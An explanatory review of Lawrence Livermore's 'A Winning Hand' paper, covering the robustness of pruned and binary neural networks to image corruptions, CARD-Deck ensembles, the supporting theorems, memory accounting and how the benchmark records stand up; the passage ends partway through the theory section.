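# Lawrence Livermore's "A Winning Hand" and the robustness of pruned neural networks

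## Why pruning was thought to make networks fragile

Pruning removes some of a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that the network is smaller and needs less computation to run. By the late 2010s, engineers could prune most of the weights from an image classifier and lose almost no accuracy on ordinary test images. However, the pruned networks did worse than the originals on noisy or otherwise altered images. In *A Winning Hand* (2021), James Diffenderfer, Brian Bartoldson, Shreya Chaganti, Jize Zhang and Bhavya Kailkhura of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California, asked whether this weakness is fundamental, or whether one network could be small, accurate and robust to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. They called such a network a CARD, short for compact,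 accurate and robust deep neural network.

Their example was a Mars rover, which has to interpret noisy spectra and runs on a battery that limits the size of the network it can carry. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's own work raises similar problems. Much of it is what the laboratory calls "high regret" work, where a faulty decision can endanger people or cost a great deal. Its examples include threat detection and fusion research.

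Laboratory Directed Research and Development, the laboratory's internal research programme, funded the work. Kailkhura's *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists the paper among the results of a project of the same name, which dealt with both deliberate attacks on models and natural corruption of their inputs. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Diffenderfer, then a postdoctoral researcher, and Kailkhura both belonged to its Center for Applied Scientific Computing. Kailkhura later led the laboratory's "AI Safety" team, according to its *CASC Newsletter*.

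### Pruning, lottery tickets and binary weights

A dense network trains with all its weights and serves as the baseline for a pruned one. Pruning sets some weights to zero, so they no longer affect the network's output. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so at 95% sparsity one weight in twenty remains. The simplest rule is to remove the weights with the smallest absolute values. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Lost in Pruning* that zeros scattered through a network do little to speed it up. Removing whole filters, the groups of weights that each respond to one pattern in an image, saves more time but is harder to do without damaging the network.

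Pruning usually reduces accuracy, and further training recovers it. Methods differ in when they prune and how they retrain. In fine-tuning, engineers prune a fully trained network and then train it a little more at a low learning rate, so that each step changes the weights only slightly. Gradual pruning removes weights little by little during a single training run.

In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed another approach, the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a dense network contains a sparse part, a "winning ticket", that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone. To find one, they trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial random values and trained again, repeating this until few weights were left. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that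 the resulting tickets were 80–90% smaller than the dense network at the same accuracy. A later version, weight rewinding, returns the remaining weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial ones. Another, learning-rate rewinding, keeps the trained values and restarts only the learning-rate schedule, which begins with large steps and ends with small ones.

Engineers can also shrink a network by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. A standard weight takes 32 bits, while a binary weight takes one, enough to record its sign. Earlier in 2021 Diffenderfer and Kailkhura had combined quantization with pruning. By choosing which weights to keep, without training any of them, they found binary subnetworks inside large random-weight networks that were 5–10% of the original size and matched or beat trained dense networks. Lawrence Livermore National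 Laboratory put the reduction in storage at about 32 times.

### Measuring robustness on corrupted images

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that a network classifies correctly. Corruption accuracy, which *A Winning Hand* calls robust accuracy, is the share of artificially corrupted images that it classifies correctly.

The main test in this dispute is CIFAR-10-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made in 2019 by corrupting the test images of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Applying 15 types of corruption at five severities to every test image produced 750,000 corrupted images. The types fall into four families, which are noise, blur, weather (such as fog or snow) and digital changes such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks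 and Dietterich did the same to ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, and called the result ImageNet-C. Networks normally train without these corruptions, so a high score means that they classify images accurately despite changes absent from their training.

Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the training images, is a common way to raise that score. Diffenderfer and colleagues used two forms of it. AugMix puts each training image through several short random chains of simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours, then blends the results in random proportions and mixes the blend with the original. An extra term in the training objective penalizes the network when its predictions for the original and altered versions differ. Gaussian-noise training is cruder and adds a random number, drawn from a bell curve, to each pixel value.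 This difference affects how to interpret the scores, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, while the designers of AugMix left out operations that overlap with the test.

### The evidence that pruning does harm

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied what pruned networks lose when their overall accuracy barely changes. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet and gradually pruned its smallest weights during training. They chose the pruning schedule that kept accuracy on clean images as high as possible, and trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity to account for chance differences between runs.

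At 90% sparsity, accuracy on images with impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, fell from 42.23% to 25.29%. This relative loss of 40% was the largest for any corruption tested. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.68% to 72.60%, a relative loss of about 5%. All 12 corruptions in the full table caused larger relative losses than that.

The harm looks narrower when measured in percentage points. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by 4.1 points on clean images and by 4.0 to 6.0 points on nine of the 12 corruptions, but by 12.6 to 16.9 points on the other three, which were all kinds of noise. The pattern was the same but milder at 70% sparsity, where accuracy fell by 1.7 points on clean images and 4.3 on impulse noise. Most of the disproportionate damage therefore came from noise, which is also the problem with the Mars rover's spectra.

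Hooker and colleagues also looked for the individual images that pruning affected, meaning those for which the pruned networks' most common prediction differed from the dense networks'. At 90% sparsity, these made up about a tenth of the ImageNet test set. They were already hard for dense networks, which classified only 39.81% of them correctly, compared with 76.75% of the whole test set. When 85 volunteers examined a sample, they judged that 43.55% of the affected images required telling apart closely related classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. Hooker and colleagues took this to mean that a network uses much of its spare capacity on rare and atypical cases. Pruning would then reduce accuracy only a little on average test images but considerably on unusual ones.

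Liebenwein and colleagues at MIT asked how much of a network one can safely remove. They defined a network's prune potential as the highest sparsity at which its accuracy stays within half a percentage point of the dense network's. They compared prune potential on clean images with that on corrupted ones, using the middle severity of each corruption. They tested several network designs and four pruning methods, two that remove single weights and two that remove filters. The results below are for removing the smallest single weights, with the prune potential on corrupted images averaged over all corruptions.

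| Network | Training data | Prune potential, clean images | Prune potential, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

Averages hide the worst cases here too. For ResNet20, a small 20-layer classifier, the prune potential under Gaussian, impulse and shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light) was close to zero, so even a little pruning lowered accuracy by more than half a point. Under JPEG compression, the network could be pruned about as much as on clean images.

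Half a point is a strict margin, so a network can have a low prune potential without losing much accuracy. Liebenwein and colleagues therefore also measured the extra error a network makes on corrupted images compared with clean ones. For ResNet20, pruning single weights raised this extra error by up to about 2 percentage points and pruning filters by up to about 3, and the increase grew with sparsity. These increases are much smaller than the 17 points that Hooker and colleagues found for impulse noise, though they average over all the corruptions and come from an easier task.

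Data augmentation reversed part of the damage. Liebenwein and colleagues added nine of the corruptions to the training images, both in the first training and in every retraining, and tested on the corruptions they had held back. The average prune potential of ResNet20 returned to around 85%, roughly its level on clean images, but for some of the held-back corruptions it remained lower or varied widely between runs. They acknowledged that the test was also fairly easy, because the held-back corruptions came from the same four families as the nine in training. A new kind of blur differs less from the training images when those images already include other blurs. They advised engineers not to prune at all where unexpected shifts may occur.

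In comparisons of dense networks at the time, larger models tended to be more robust, as *A Winning Hand* acknowledges. This also suggested that pruning, which makes a model smaller, would reduce robustness. Liebenwein and colleagues proposed a mechanism. Ordinary training tends to find solutions that work beyond the training data, even when a network has enough weights to memorize that data, and earlier research suggested that this tendency grows with the number of weights. A pruned network would therefore lose some of it. Data augmentation can make up the loss, but only for the kinds of change that the engineer thought to include.

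The argument from size is the weakest part of the case. A pruned network differs from a small dense network of the same size because it began training with all the weights of a large model. Hooker and colleagues themselves noted that compact networks trained from scratch had not matched pruned ones on clean test images. The direct measurements are stronger evidence. Two groups, using different pruning procedures and several network designs, found that pruned networks lost more accuracy under noise than expected from their accuracy on clean images.

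### Livermore's answer

Diffenderfer and colleagues gave two possible reasons for these results. The earlier studies might have used unsuitable pruning methods, or they might have pruned networks that had too few surplus weights. If so, a suitable method and a large enough starting network could avoid the harm. The group compared six pruning methods to test this.

Both reasons fit the study by Hooker and colleagues fairly well. They used gradual pruning without rewinding, and the four-point drop in accuracy on clean images at 90% sparsity suggests that their ResNet-50 had few surplus weights for a task with 1,000 classes. Their wide network for CIFAR-10 fell only from 94.53% to 94.14% on clean images at the same sparsity, and they too suspected that the damage depends on how many surplus weights a network has for its task. But they measured accuracy on corrupted images only for ImageNet,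 so their study doesn't show whether the wide network stayed robust.

The reply to Liebenwein and colleagues is less complete. After each round of pruning, they used learning-rate rewinding, which retrains the network for the full original period with the original learning-rate schedule. They took the method from a 2020 paper by Alex Renda, Frankle and Carbin, which the Livermore group also cites as its source. An unsuitable method therefore cannot be the whole explanation, unless learning-rate rewinding is itself unsuitable. Network size explains some of the rest. ResNet20 is small, and WRN16-8, a network with eight times the usual number of filters per layer, lost only 2.3 points of prune potential under corruption. VGG16 is harder to explain by size, because it could spare as many weights as WRN16-8 on clean images and was retrained the same way, but it lost 17 points.

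## Livermore's evidence that some pruned networks are more robust

The Livermore group proposed the CARD hypothesis, which states that if a neural network has enough surplus weights, a suitable compression scheme can produce a compact version with accuracy and robustness comparable to or higher than those of the same network trained without compression. Compression means pruning, with or without binary weights.

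The words "enough" and "suitable" make this claim hard to refute, because any fragile pruned network may have been pruned with the wrong method or been too small. One clear success, however, supports the claim. It is more useful to ask which methods succeed, on which networks and by how much.

### The six pruning methods

Every pruning method produces a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep, and determines the values of the remaining weights. *A Winning Hand* compares six methods in three groups, which differ in when they choose the mask and what happens to the weights afterwards.

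**Traditional methods.** For fine-tuning, the group pruned each network in one step after 160 epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and then trained it for another 40. Gradual magnitude pruning took 160 epochs in all and removed weights between epochs 5 and 110. The sparsity at epoch $t$ follows a cubic curve,

$$s_t = s_f\left[1-\left(1-\frac{t-5}{105}\right)^3\right],$$

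where $s_f$ is the final sparsity. Pruning is therefore fast at first and slow later. On the way to 95%, the network reaches 83% sparsity by the halfway point.

Rewinding methods repeatedly train the network in full, remove the smallest fifth of the remaining weights, and retrain. After $k$ rounds, $0.8^k$ of the weights remain, so ten rounds give 89% sparsity and thirteen give about 95%. Thirteen rounds involve far more training than the dense network gets. For ResNet-18, weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding both went back to about epoch 12. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020) found in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* that both methods gave more accurate networks than fine-tuning.

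**Initialization tickets.** Edgepopup never trains the weights. It gives each random weight a score, keeps the weights with the highest scores and uses the training images to adjust the scores. Biprop, which Diffenderfer and Kailkhura (2021) introduced in *Multi-Prize Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, does this while also making the weights binary:

1. Draw random weights $W$ and random scores $S$, and record only the sign of each weight, $B = \mathrm{sign}(W)$.
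2. Run training images through the current network and adjust the scores in the direction that reduces its errors.
3. In the mask $M$, set the weights with the smallest absolute scores to 0 and the others to 1.
4. For each layer, compute a scale $\alpha$, the average absolute value of the original weights that the mask keeps. The layer's weights are now $\alpha(M \odot B)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so each weight is $-\alpha$, 0 or $\alpha$.
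5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 250 epochs in Livermore's experiments.

Step 2 is difficult because a mask entry jumps from 0 to 1 when its score crosses a threshold and is constant everywhere else, so its slope doesn't show which way to move the score. Biprop therefore computes the slope as if the mask entry rose steadily with the score. This also gives new scores to weights outside the current network, so a weight that the method dropped early can return later.

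The Livermore group started edgepopup from random weights that already had only two values, so it produced binary networks, as biprop did. All six methods pruned globally, so they could remove a larger share of the weights from some layers than from others. The group also ran edgepopup and biprop with layerwise pruning, which removes the same share from every layer.

### Results across five networks

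The main experiment used five image classifiers of different sizes. Some were VGG networks, which are plain stacks of layers, and some were ResNets, which add shortcuts that carry signals past layers. The group pruned each classifier to 50, 60, 80, 90 and 95% sparsity with each of the six methods and repeated every combination five times. This produced 750 pruned networks, which the group compared with five dense copies of each classifier. The group trained all the networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the clean test set and CIFAR-10-C.

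The traditional methods lowered corruption accuracy below that of the dense networks, especially at high sparsity, as earlier studies had suggested. Rewinding produced consistent, moderate gains in both clean and corruption accuracy. Initialization tickets often gained more on corrupted images, even where their clean accuracy was slightly below the dense network's.

As expected under the hypothesis, larger starting networks of each type produced initialization tickets that performed better at high sparsity. Smaller networks also produced robust tickets, but at lower sparsity.

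Since edgepopup and biprop both produced binary networks, the binary weights might have caused the gain. To check, the group ran edgepopup on random weights at full precision. These tickets still beat the dense networks on corrupted images at some sparsities, but the binary ones gained most. Global pruning also gave more robust tickets than layerwise pruning at nearly every sparsity, although layerwise pruning gave each network's most accurate ticket on clean images.

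### ResNet-18 in detail

The paper's *Supplementary Material* gives exact figures for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, with ordinary, AugMix and Gaussian noise training. Each cell below shows clean accuracy followed by corruption accuracy, in per cent. The edgepopup and biprop figures are for global pruning.

| Method | Ordinary, 80% sparsity | Ordinary, 95% sparsity | AugMix, 80% sparsity | AugMix, 95% sparsity |
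|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (no pruning) | 95.1 / 73.7 | 95.1 / 73.7 | 95.5 / 89.2 | 95.5 / 89.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.6 / 73.6 | 93.4 / 68.0 | 95.6 / 88.7 | 93.8 / 85.4 |
| Gradual pruning | 94.3 / 73.0 | 93.9 / 73.0 | 95.1 / 88.2 | 94.6 / 87.2 |
| Weight rewinding | 94.9 / 74.4 | 95.1 / 74.3 | 95.6 / 89.4 | 95.8 / 89.7 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.6 / 75.7 | 95.7 / 75.6 | 96.1 / 89.8 | 96.1 / 89.6 |
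| Edgepopup | 93.7 / 76.7 | 94.0 / 73.1 | 94.3 / 87.8 | 94.5 / 87.8 |
| Biprop | 93.7 / 76.1 | 93.8 / 73.8 | 93.9 / 87.5 | 94.2 / 87.5 |

With ordinary training, learning-rate rewinding at 95% sparsity beat the dense network by 0.6 points on clean images and 1.9 points on corrupted ones. This is a clear but modest example of what the hypothesis predicts. At 80% sparsity, Edgepopup gained more on corrupted images, 3.0 points, but lost 1.4 points on clean ones, and its advantage was gone by 95% sparsity.

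Of the traditional methods, fine-tuning lost 5.7 points of corruption accuracy at 95% sparsity, while gradual pruning lost 0.7 and ended level with edgepopup. So for this network, the evidence that traditional pruning does serious harm comes almost entirely from fine-tuning.

AugMix changed the ranking. It raised the dense network's corruption accuracy by 15.5 points, far more than any pruning method did, and left less room for improvement. With AugMix, learning-rate rewinding at 95% sparsity beat the dense network by only 0.4 points. Every initialization ticket did worse than the dense network, with corruption accuracies between 84.7% and 88.4% across both kinds of pruning and all three sparsities in the supplement. At 80% sparsity, plain fine-tuning did better than any of these tickets.

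Differences of this size need some care, because the supplement's tables give slightly different results for the same networks. At 95% sparsity, learning-rate rewinding with AugMix scores 89.6% in the summary table and 90.1% in the breakdown by corruption type. The largest such discrepancy for ResNet-18 is 0.8 points, for weight rewinding with ordinary training. The summary also appears to swap the headings for layerwise and global pruning, since the breakdown has them the other way round and matches the supplement's text. These discrepancies don't change whether a method scores above or below the dense network, but they do mean that a gain of 0.4 points from a single network would be weak evidence.

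Results on three other networks strengthen the evidence for learning-rate rewinding. With AugMix and 95% sparsity, it raised corruption accuracy from 88.2% to 89.3% for ResNeXt-29, from 88.9% to 90.4% for ResNet-50 and from 89.3% to 90.8% for WideResNet-18, a double-width ResNet-18. Clean accuracy also rose in all three. Initialization tickets again fell short, though Edgepopup on ResNet-50 reached 89.1% at 90% sparsity, just above the dense network.

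### Which corruptions account for the gains

With ordinary training at 80% sparsity, edgepopup improved ResNet-18's average accuracy over 15 corruptions, but more than four-fifths of the gain came from three kinds of noise. Accuracy rose from 46.5% to 64.4% under Gaussian noise, from 59.1% to 71.6% under shot noise and from 54.0% to 64.4% under impulse noise. It rose by 4.6 points under JPEG compression. Under each of the other 11 corruptions it changed by no more than 2 points, with slight drops for snow, fog, brightness and contrast.

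This is striking because Hooker and colleagues had found that pruning did the most damage under noise. It also suggests why the tickets lost their lead under AugMix. AugMix training raised the dense network's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 46.5% to 81.7%, so the dense network already had most of the robustness that edgepopup could add. With AugMix, the edgepopup ticket was 1.4 to 2.7 points less accurate than the dense network on every kind of blur and weather.

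Learning-rate rewinding helped with other corruptions. At 95% sparsity and with ordinary training, it improved on the dense network's accuracy by 3.0 to 4.6 points on the four kinds of blur, but accuracy on Gaussian noise slipped from 46.5% to 46.1%. The method's better average would therefore be a poor guide for an application such as the Mars rover's noisy spectra.

### Adding one frequency at a time

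The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C cover only some of the ways in which an image can change. To look beyond them, the Livermore group used a test that Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) set out in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low spatial frequencies make up its broad, gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies make up fine detail. The test adds a single wave pattern to every test image and records how often the network then makes a mistake:

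$$X' = X + r\,\varepsilon\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $X$ is the image and $U_{i,j}$ is a wave pattern of one frequency and direction, scaled to a total size (norm) of 1. The sign $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the pattern's strength. Measuring the error rate for every frequency gives a heat map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest at the edges.

The group used strengths of 3, 4 and 6, which change a typical pixel in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.09, 0.13 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yin and colleagues had already found that an ordinarily trained network is highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise made networks much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest ones, where fog and contrast changes have most of their effect.

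*A Winning Hand* shows the maps for Conv8, a small VGG-type network, at 80% sparsity. Edgepopup and biprop reduced the error rate at nearly all frequencies, by up to 50 percentage points. Rewinding improved it mildly to moderately over much of the range, and learning-rate rewinding did better than weight rewinding in a few regions. The traditional methods made the network worse at more frequencies than the other methods did, in some cases by 10 points. The initialization tickets still differed visibly from the dense network at 95% sparsity.

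These maps are good evidence that the gains don't depend on the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. However, the 50 points are a maximum for certain frequencies and strengths, and are a poor guide to the average. A better heat map also doesn't guarantee better results on natural corruptions, because a corruption like fog has structure that noise with the same frequencies lacks. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, it became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

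### Why a random network can contain a robust one

A network can classify images even when its weights are untrained. Theorem 1 of Diffenderfer and Kailkhura provides the theoretical support for the CARD hypothesis by showing that a large enough random network contains a close copy of any given dense network of a certain type.

The theorem covers fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. The units apply the function $\sigma(a) = \max(0, a)$, known as ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let $F$ be a target network of this kind with $\ell$ layers, at most $n$ units per layer and weights of limited size. Choose a permitted error $\varepsilon$ and a permitted chance of failure $\delta$. Then a random binary network with $2\ell$ layers and a width of

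$$O\!\left(\frac{\ell n^{3/2}}{\varepsilon} + \ell n \log\frac{\ell n}{\delta}\right)$$

contains, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a binary subnetwork $G$ such that

$$\lVert G(x) - F(x)\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for every input $x$ whose entries lie between $-1$ and 1. The symbol $O$ means that the required width grows no faster than the expression in brackets, up to a constant factor.

The proof builds up the copy one weight at a time. Suppose the target multiplies an input by 0.37 and the permitted error is 0.05. Seven steps of 0.05 make 0.35, which is close enough. Each step needs a pair of random units, because a ReLU unit passes on only positive numbers. One unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones, and together they restore the input because $\sigma(a) - \sigma(-a) = a$. The copy therefore needs 14 units with the right signs.

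A random unit has one input sign and one output sign, so it matches a required combination a quarter of the time. A large enough pool of units almost certainly contains a suitable set. Under the proof's bound, 405 random units are enough for a 99% chance of copying this one weight, and pruning removes all but the 14 needed. Repeating this construction for every weight in a layer copies that layer with two binary layers, so the random network needs twice the depth.

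The guarantee covers corrupted images as well as clean ones because it holds for all inputs in the permitted range. A classifier picks the class with the highest score. Each of the copy's scores is within $\varepsilon$ of the target's, so the copy picks the same class whenever the target's top score exceeds the next by more than $2\varepsilon$. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, the copy has almost the same accuracy as the target on both clean and corrupted images.

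For the same reason, the theorem cannot explain why a pruned network would do better than the dense one. A close copy also reproduces the dense network's mistakes. If the dense network misclassifies a noisy ship as a truck by a clear margin, so does the copy, and their answers can differ only when the top classes are nearly tied. If the target were a more robust network, the theorem would guarantee that a copy of it exists, but would give no reason to expect edgepopup or biprop to find that copy using only ordinary training images.

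The theorem also does not match the hypothesis, which compares a pruned network with the same network trained densely. The theorem's random network is deeper and much wider than its target. The copy constructed in the proof is also not compact in the usual sense. In the example, one ordinary weight becomes 28 binary ones, an input and an output weight for each of the 14 units. The small, robust tickets in the experiments are considerably better than the theorem guarantees, and the theorem does not apply to rewinding, the only approach that consistently kept its advantage under AugMix.

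## Ensembles of pruned networks and their benchmark records

Several pruned networks can fit in the memory that one dense network needs. The Livermore group used this to build ensembles, called CARD-Decks, that combine the predictions of several pruned networks. The best decks set records on CIFAR-10-C and on CIFAR-100-C, its counterpart with 100 classes.

### How a CARD-Deck works

A deck holds two, four or six networks of one design, pruned by the same method to the same sparsity. Half train with AugMix and half with Gaussian noise, which gives the halves different strengths. For example, *A Winning Hand* reports results for two ResNet-18 networks pruned to 95% sparsity with learning-rate rewinding. On images with Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network classified 91.9% correctly and the AugMix network 79.2%. On images with altered contrast, the AugMix network classified 92.4% correctly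 and the noise-trained network 70.2%.

The simple version of the deck averages the predictions of all its networks. The adaptive version uses only the half that it estimates will suit the images better, so a six-network deck runs three networks. To choose the half, it measures the spectrum of a batch of 100 test images, meaning how much of each spatial frequency they contain. It compares this with the spectra of 5,000 stored training images for each augmentation and picks the half with the better match. This selection step, called the gate, needs no labels.

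The gate sent every batch with Gaussian or impulse noise to the noise-trained networks, and every batch with fog, snow, contrast changes or motion blur to the AugMix networks. Its clearest mistakes were on JPEG compression, where it always chose AugMix although the noise-trained networks did better, and on frost, where it chose the noise-trained networks 61% of the time although AugMix did better. These mistakes reduced accuracy only slightly. With the two ResNet-18 networks above, always choosing the better one for each corruption would give an average accuracy of about 91.7%, while the adaptive deck reached 91.0% and the AugMix network alone about 90%.

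However, the gate assumes that test images arrive in batches that share a corruption, as they did in these tests. If half of a batch were foggy and half noisy, the combined spectrum might match neither set of training images, and the gate would have to make one choice for both halves. A device that must classify each image as it arrives has no batch to measure. The assumption is reasonable for a single camera with a constant fault, such as a noisy sensor on a rover, but less so for a service that receives photographs from many people.

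### The records and their present standing

Each record deck consisted of six WideResNet-18 networks, pruned to 95% sparsity with learning-rate rewinding and used with the gate. On CIFAR-10, the 53.58 MB deck reached 96.8% clean accuracy and 92.75% corruption accuracy. The previous best, a 94.12 MB ResNet-50, reached 94.93% and 92.17%. It was trained with AdversarialAugment, which alters training images by passing them through another network whose weights have been changed to make the results hard to classify. On CIFAR-100, the deck reached 80.6% and 71.3%, against 78.90% and 65.14% for the previous best, a network trained with AugMix.

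The group took these earlier records from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. In August 2025 the deck still ranked first there on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with 92.78% accuracy, but it was tied with a single network. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) had trained that network by combining data augmentation with noise and with a method that keeps predictions stable when the input changes. The network was also slightly more accurate on clean images, with 96.73% against the deck's 96.56%. It was a WideResNet-28-4, a standard design whose roughly 5.8 million weights take about 23 MB even without pruning, less than half the memory of the deck.

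First place is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the newest entries in that table date from 2022. In May 2026, *RobustBench*, the software package by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that accompanies the leaderboard, still listed the deck first for CIFAR-100, with 71.08% accuracy on corrupted images. But the package omits some models on the full leaderboard, including the NoisyMix network that tied for first place on CIFAR-10.

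The leaderboard's scores are closer to the simple deck's than to the adaptive one's. On CIFAR-100, for example, the listed deck has a clean accuracy of 79.93%, while the Livermore group reported 80.1% for the simple deck and 80.6% for the adaptive one. If the listed deck is the simple one, its place on the leaderboard doesn't depend on the assumption about batches.

### What each ingredient added

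The CIFAR-10 record combined four changes to an ordinary ResNet-18. Adding them one at a time gives the following corruption accuracies.

| Network | Corruption accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-18, ordinary training | 73.7% | |
| The same, trained with AugMix | 89.2% | 15.5 |
| The same, twice as wide | 89.3% | 0.1 |
| The same, pruned to 96% sparsity | 91.24% | 1.9 |
| Adaptive deck of six pruned networks | 92.75% | 1.5 |

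AugMix accounts for about four-fifths of the total gain. The split between pruning and the deck is less certain, because 91.24% is a high score for a single pruned network of this kind. The average over three runs at 95% sparsity was 90.8%. If that average is used instead, pruning added 1.5 points and the deck added almost 2.

The last step adds more networks, but it also introduces training on Gaussian noise, one of the 15 corruptions in the test. In the published ResNet-18 results, a simple deck of six networks at 95% sparsity scored 89.3% under Gaussian noise, 10.1 points above a single AugMix network pruned the same way. It gained 6.3 points under shot noise but lost 2.1 on contrast and 1.2 on fog. The two kinds of noise together account for about two-thirds of the deck's net gain. The gain under Gaussian noise alone raised the deck's 15-corruption average by about 0.7 points. The record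 deck beat AdversarialAugment by 0.58 points, so the overlap between training and test may have decided the record.

AdversarialAugment had its own advantage over the deck, which used no extra data. According to RobustBench, AdversarialAugment used extra data indirectly, through networks already trained on other image collections.

All the decks in the tables of *A Winning Hand* consist of pruned networks, while the dense baselines are single networks. To credit pruning with the record, the deck would have to be compared with an ensemble of dense networks, half trained with AugMix and half with Gaussian noise. Ensembles often beat their individual members, so some of the deck's advantage would probably remain without pruning.

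The CIFAR-100 results suggest that nearly all the improvement over a single dense network came from combining networks and adding a second augmentation. A dense WideResNet-18 trained with AugMix scored 66.1% on corrupted images, already above the previous record of 65.14%. Croce and colleagues list a single network pruned with learning-rate rewinding at 66.45%, about a third of a point higher than the dense network. The six-network decks scored 71.1% and 71.3%.

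Pruning more clearly helps by making the ensemble small enough to be practical. Six dense WideResNet-18 networks would take about 1.07 GB, 20 times as much as the pruned deck. A single dense network takes 179 MB, more than three times as much as all six pruned networks together.

### Simple and adaptive decks compared

The gate seems valuable in small decks and almost useless in large ones. These are the corruption accuracies on CIFAR-10-C for WideResNet-18 decks at 95% sparsity:

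| Networks in the deck | Learning-rate rewinding, simple | Learning-rate rewinding, adaptive | Biprop, simple | Biprop, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.8% | 91.8% | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| 6 | 92.7% | 92.75% | 90.0% | 90.5% |

The two-network results are a poor test of the gate because the simple decks don't seem to have averaged their networks' outputs. With learning-rate rewinding, the simple deck scored 90.8%, the same as its AugMix network alone. With biprop, it scored 84.9%, the same as its noise-trained network alone, although its AugMix network scored 88.6%.

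The ResNet-18 results for individual corruptions suggest the same thing. At 80% sparsity, the simple two-network biprop deck had the same accuracy as its AugMix network, to one decimal place, on 13 of the 15 corruptions. Under Gaussian noise both scored 82.9%, while the noise-trained network scored 90.3%. If the deck had averaged the two networks' confidence in each class, the noise-trained network should have visibly changed the results. The pattern would make sense if each network voted for a single class and one of them decided every tie.

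The gate's one-point gain with two networks therefore seems to be relative to a single network. Larger decks give a fairer comparison. In those, the gate added 0.05 to 0.1 points with learning-rate rewinding and 0.5 to 1.1 with biprop. On CIFAR-100, it added 0.2 points to the six-network deck with learning-rate rewinding. For the best decks, the gate's main benefit is halving the number of networks that run on each image.

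### How much memory the networks need

The most striking memory figures are for binary networks. A dense ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, which take 358 Mbit at 32 bits each. At 95% sparsity about 560,000 weights remain, and *A Winning Hand* gives the size of the binary version as 0.56 Mbit, about a 640-fold reduction. This figure counts one bit for each remaining weight and leaves out the mask, which is needed to match the stored bits to their connections.

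Information theory gives the least space that the mask can take. If a share $p$ of the weights remains and their positions follow no pattern that a compression program could use, the mask needs on average at least

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits for every weight in the original network. For $p = 0.05$ this is 0.286 bits, or about 3.2 Mbit for the whole of ResNet-18. The total is then about 3.8 Mbit, and the reduction is about 95 times. A simpler format, with one bit per original weight to mark whether it remains, would bring the total to 11.7 Mbit and the reduction to about 30 times.

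The omission is especially important for initialization tickets, because the mask holds almost everything they learned. A random number generator sets the signs of their weights, so a device could recreate the signs from the generator's seed instead of storing them. The published figure counts these signs but omits the mask, which the device must store.

The record deck's 53.58 MB also excludes the masks, but its weights take 32 bits each, so the correction is smaller. Fully compressed masks would bring the total to about 63 MB, and masks with one bit per original weight would bring it to about 87 MB. Both are still below the previous record holder's 94.12 MB. If the device instead stored a 32-bit position for each remaining weight, the deck would need about 107 MB, more than the previous record holder. The 53.58 MB also excludes the gate's reference images, which would take about 31 MB for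 10,000 raw images, although a device could store a summary of their spectra in less space.

Lower memory use doesn't guarantee faster or more efficient computation. The Livermore group acknowledged that getting the full benefit of its networks requires specialized hardware.

### What the theory shows about decks

Corollary 2 extends the group's theoretical argument from single networks to decks. It follows from the result that a large enough random network contains a close copy of a given target. If a copy of each of $n$ target networks exists with probability at least $1-\delta$, then with probability at least $(1-\delta)^n$ there is a deck whose weighted average output is within the same error $\varepsilon$ of the targets' weighted average. With six networks and a 1% chance of failure for each, that probability is about 94%. As with single networks, training might not find such a deck.

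Theorem 3 concerns the gate. It builds on a lower limit for a deck's robustness:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(\text{deck}) \ge \sum_{a,c} w_{a,c}\left(T_a-G_a-S_{a,c}\right)$$

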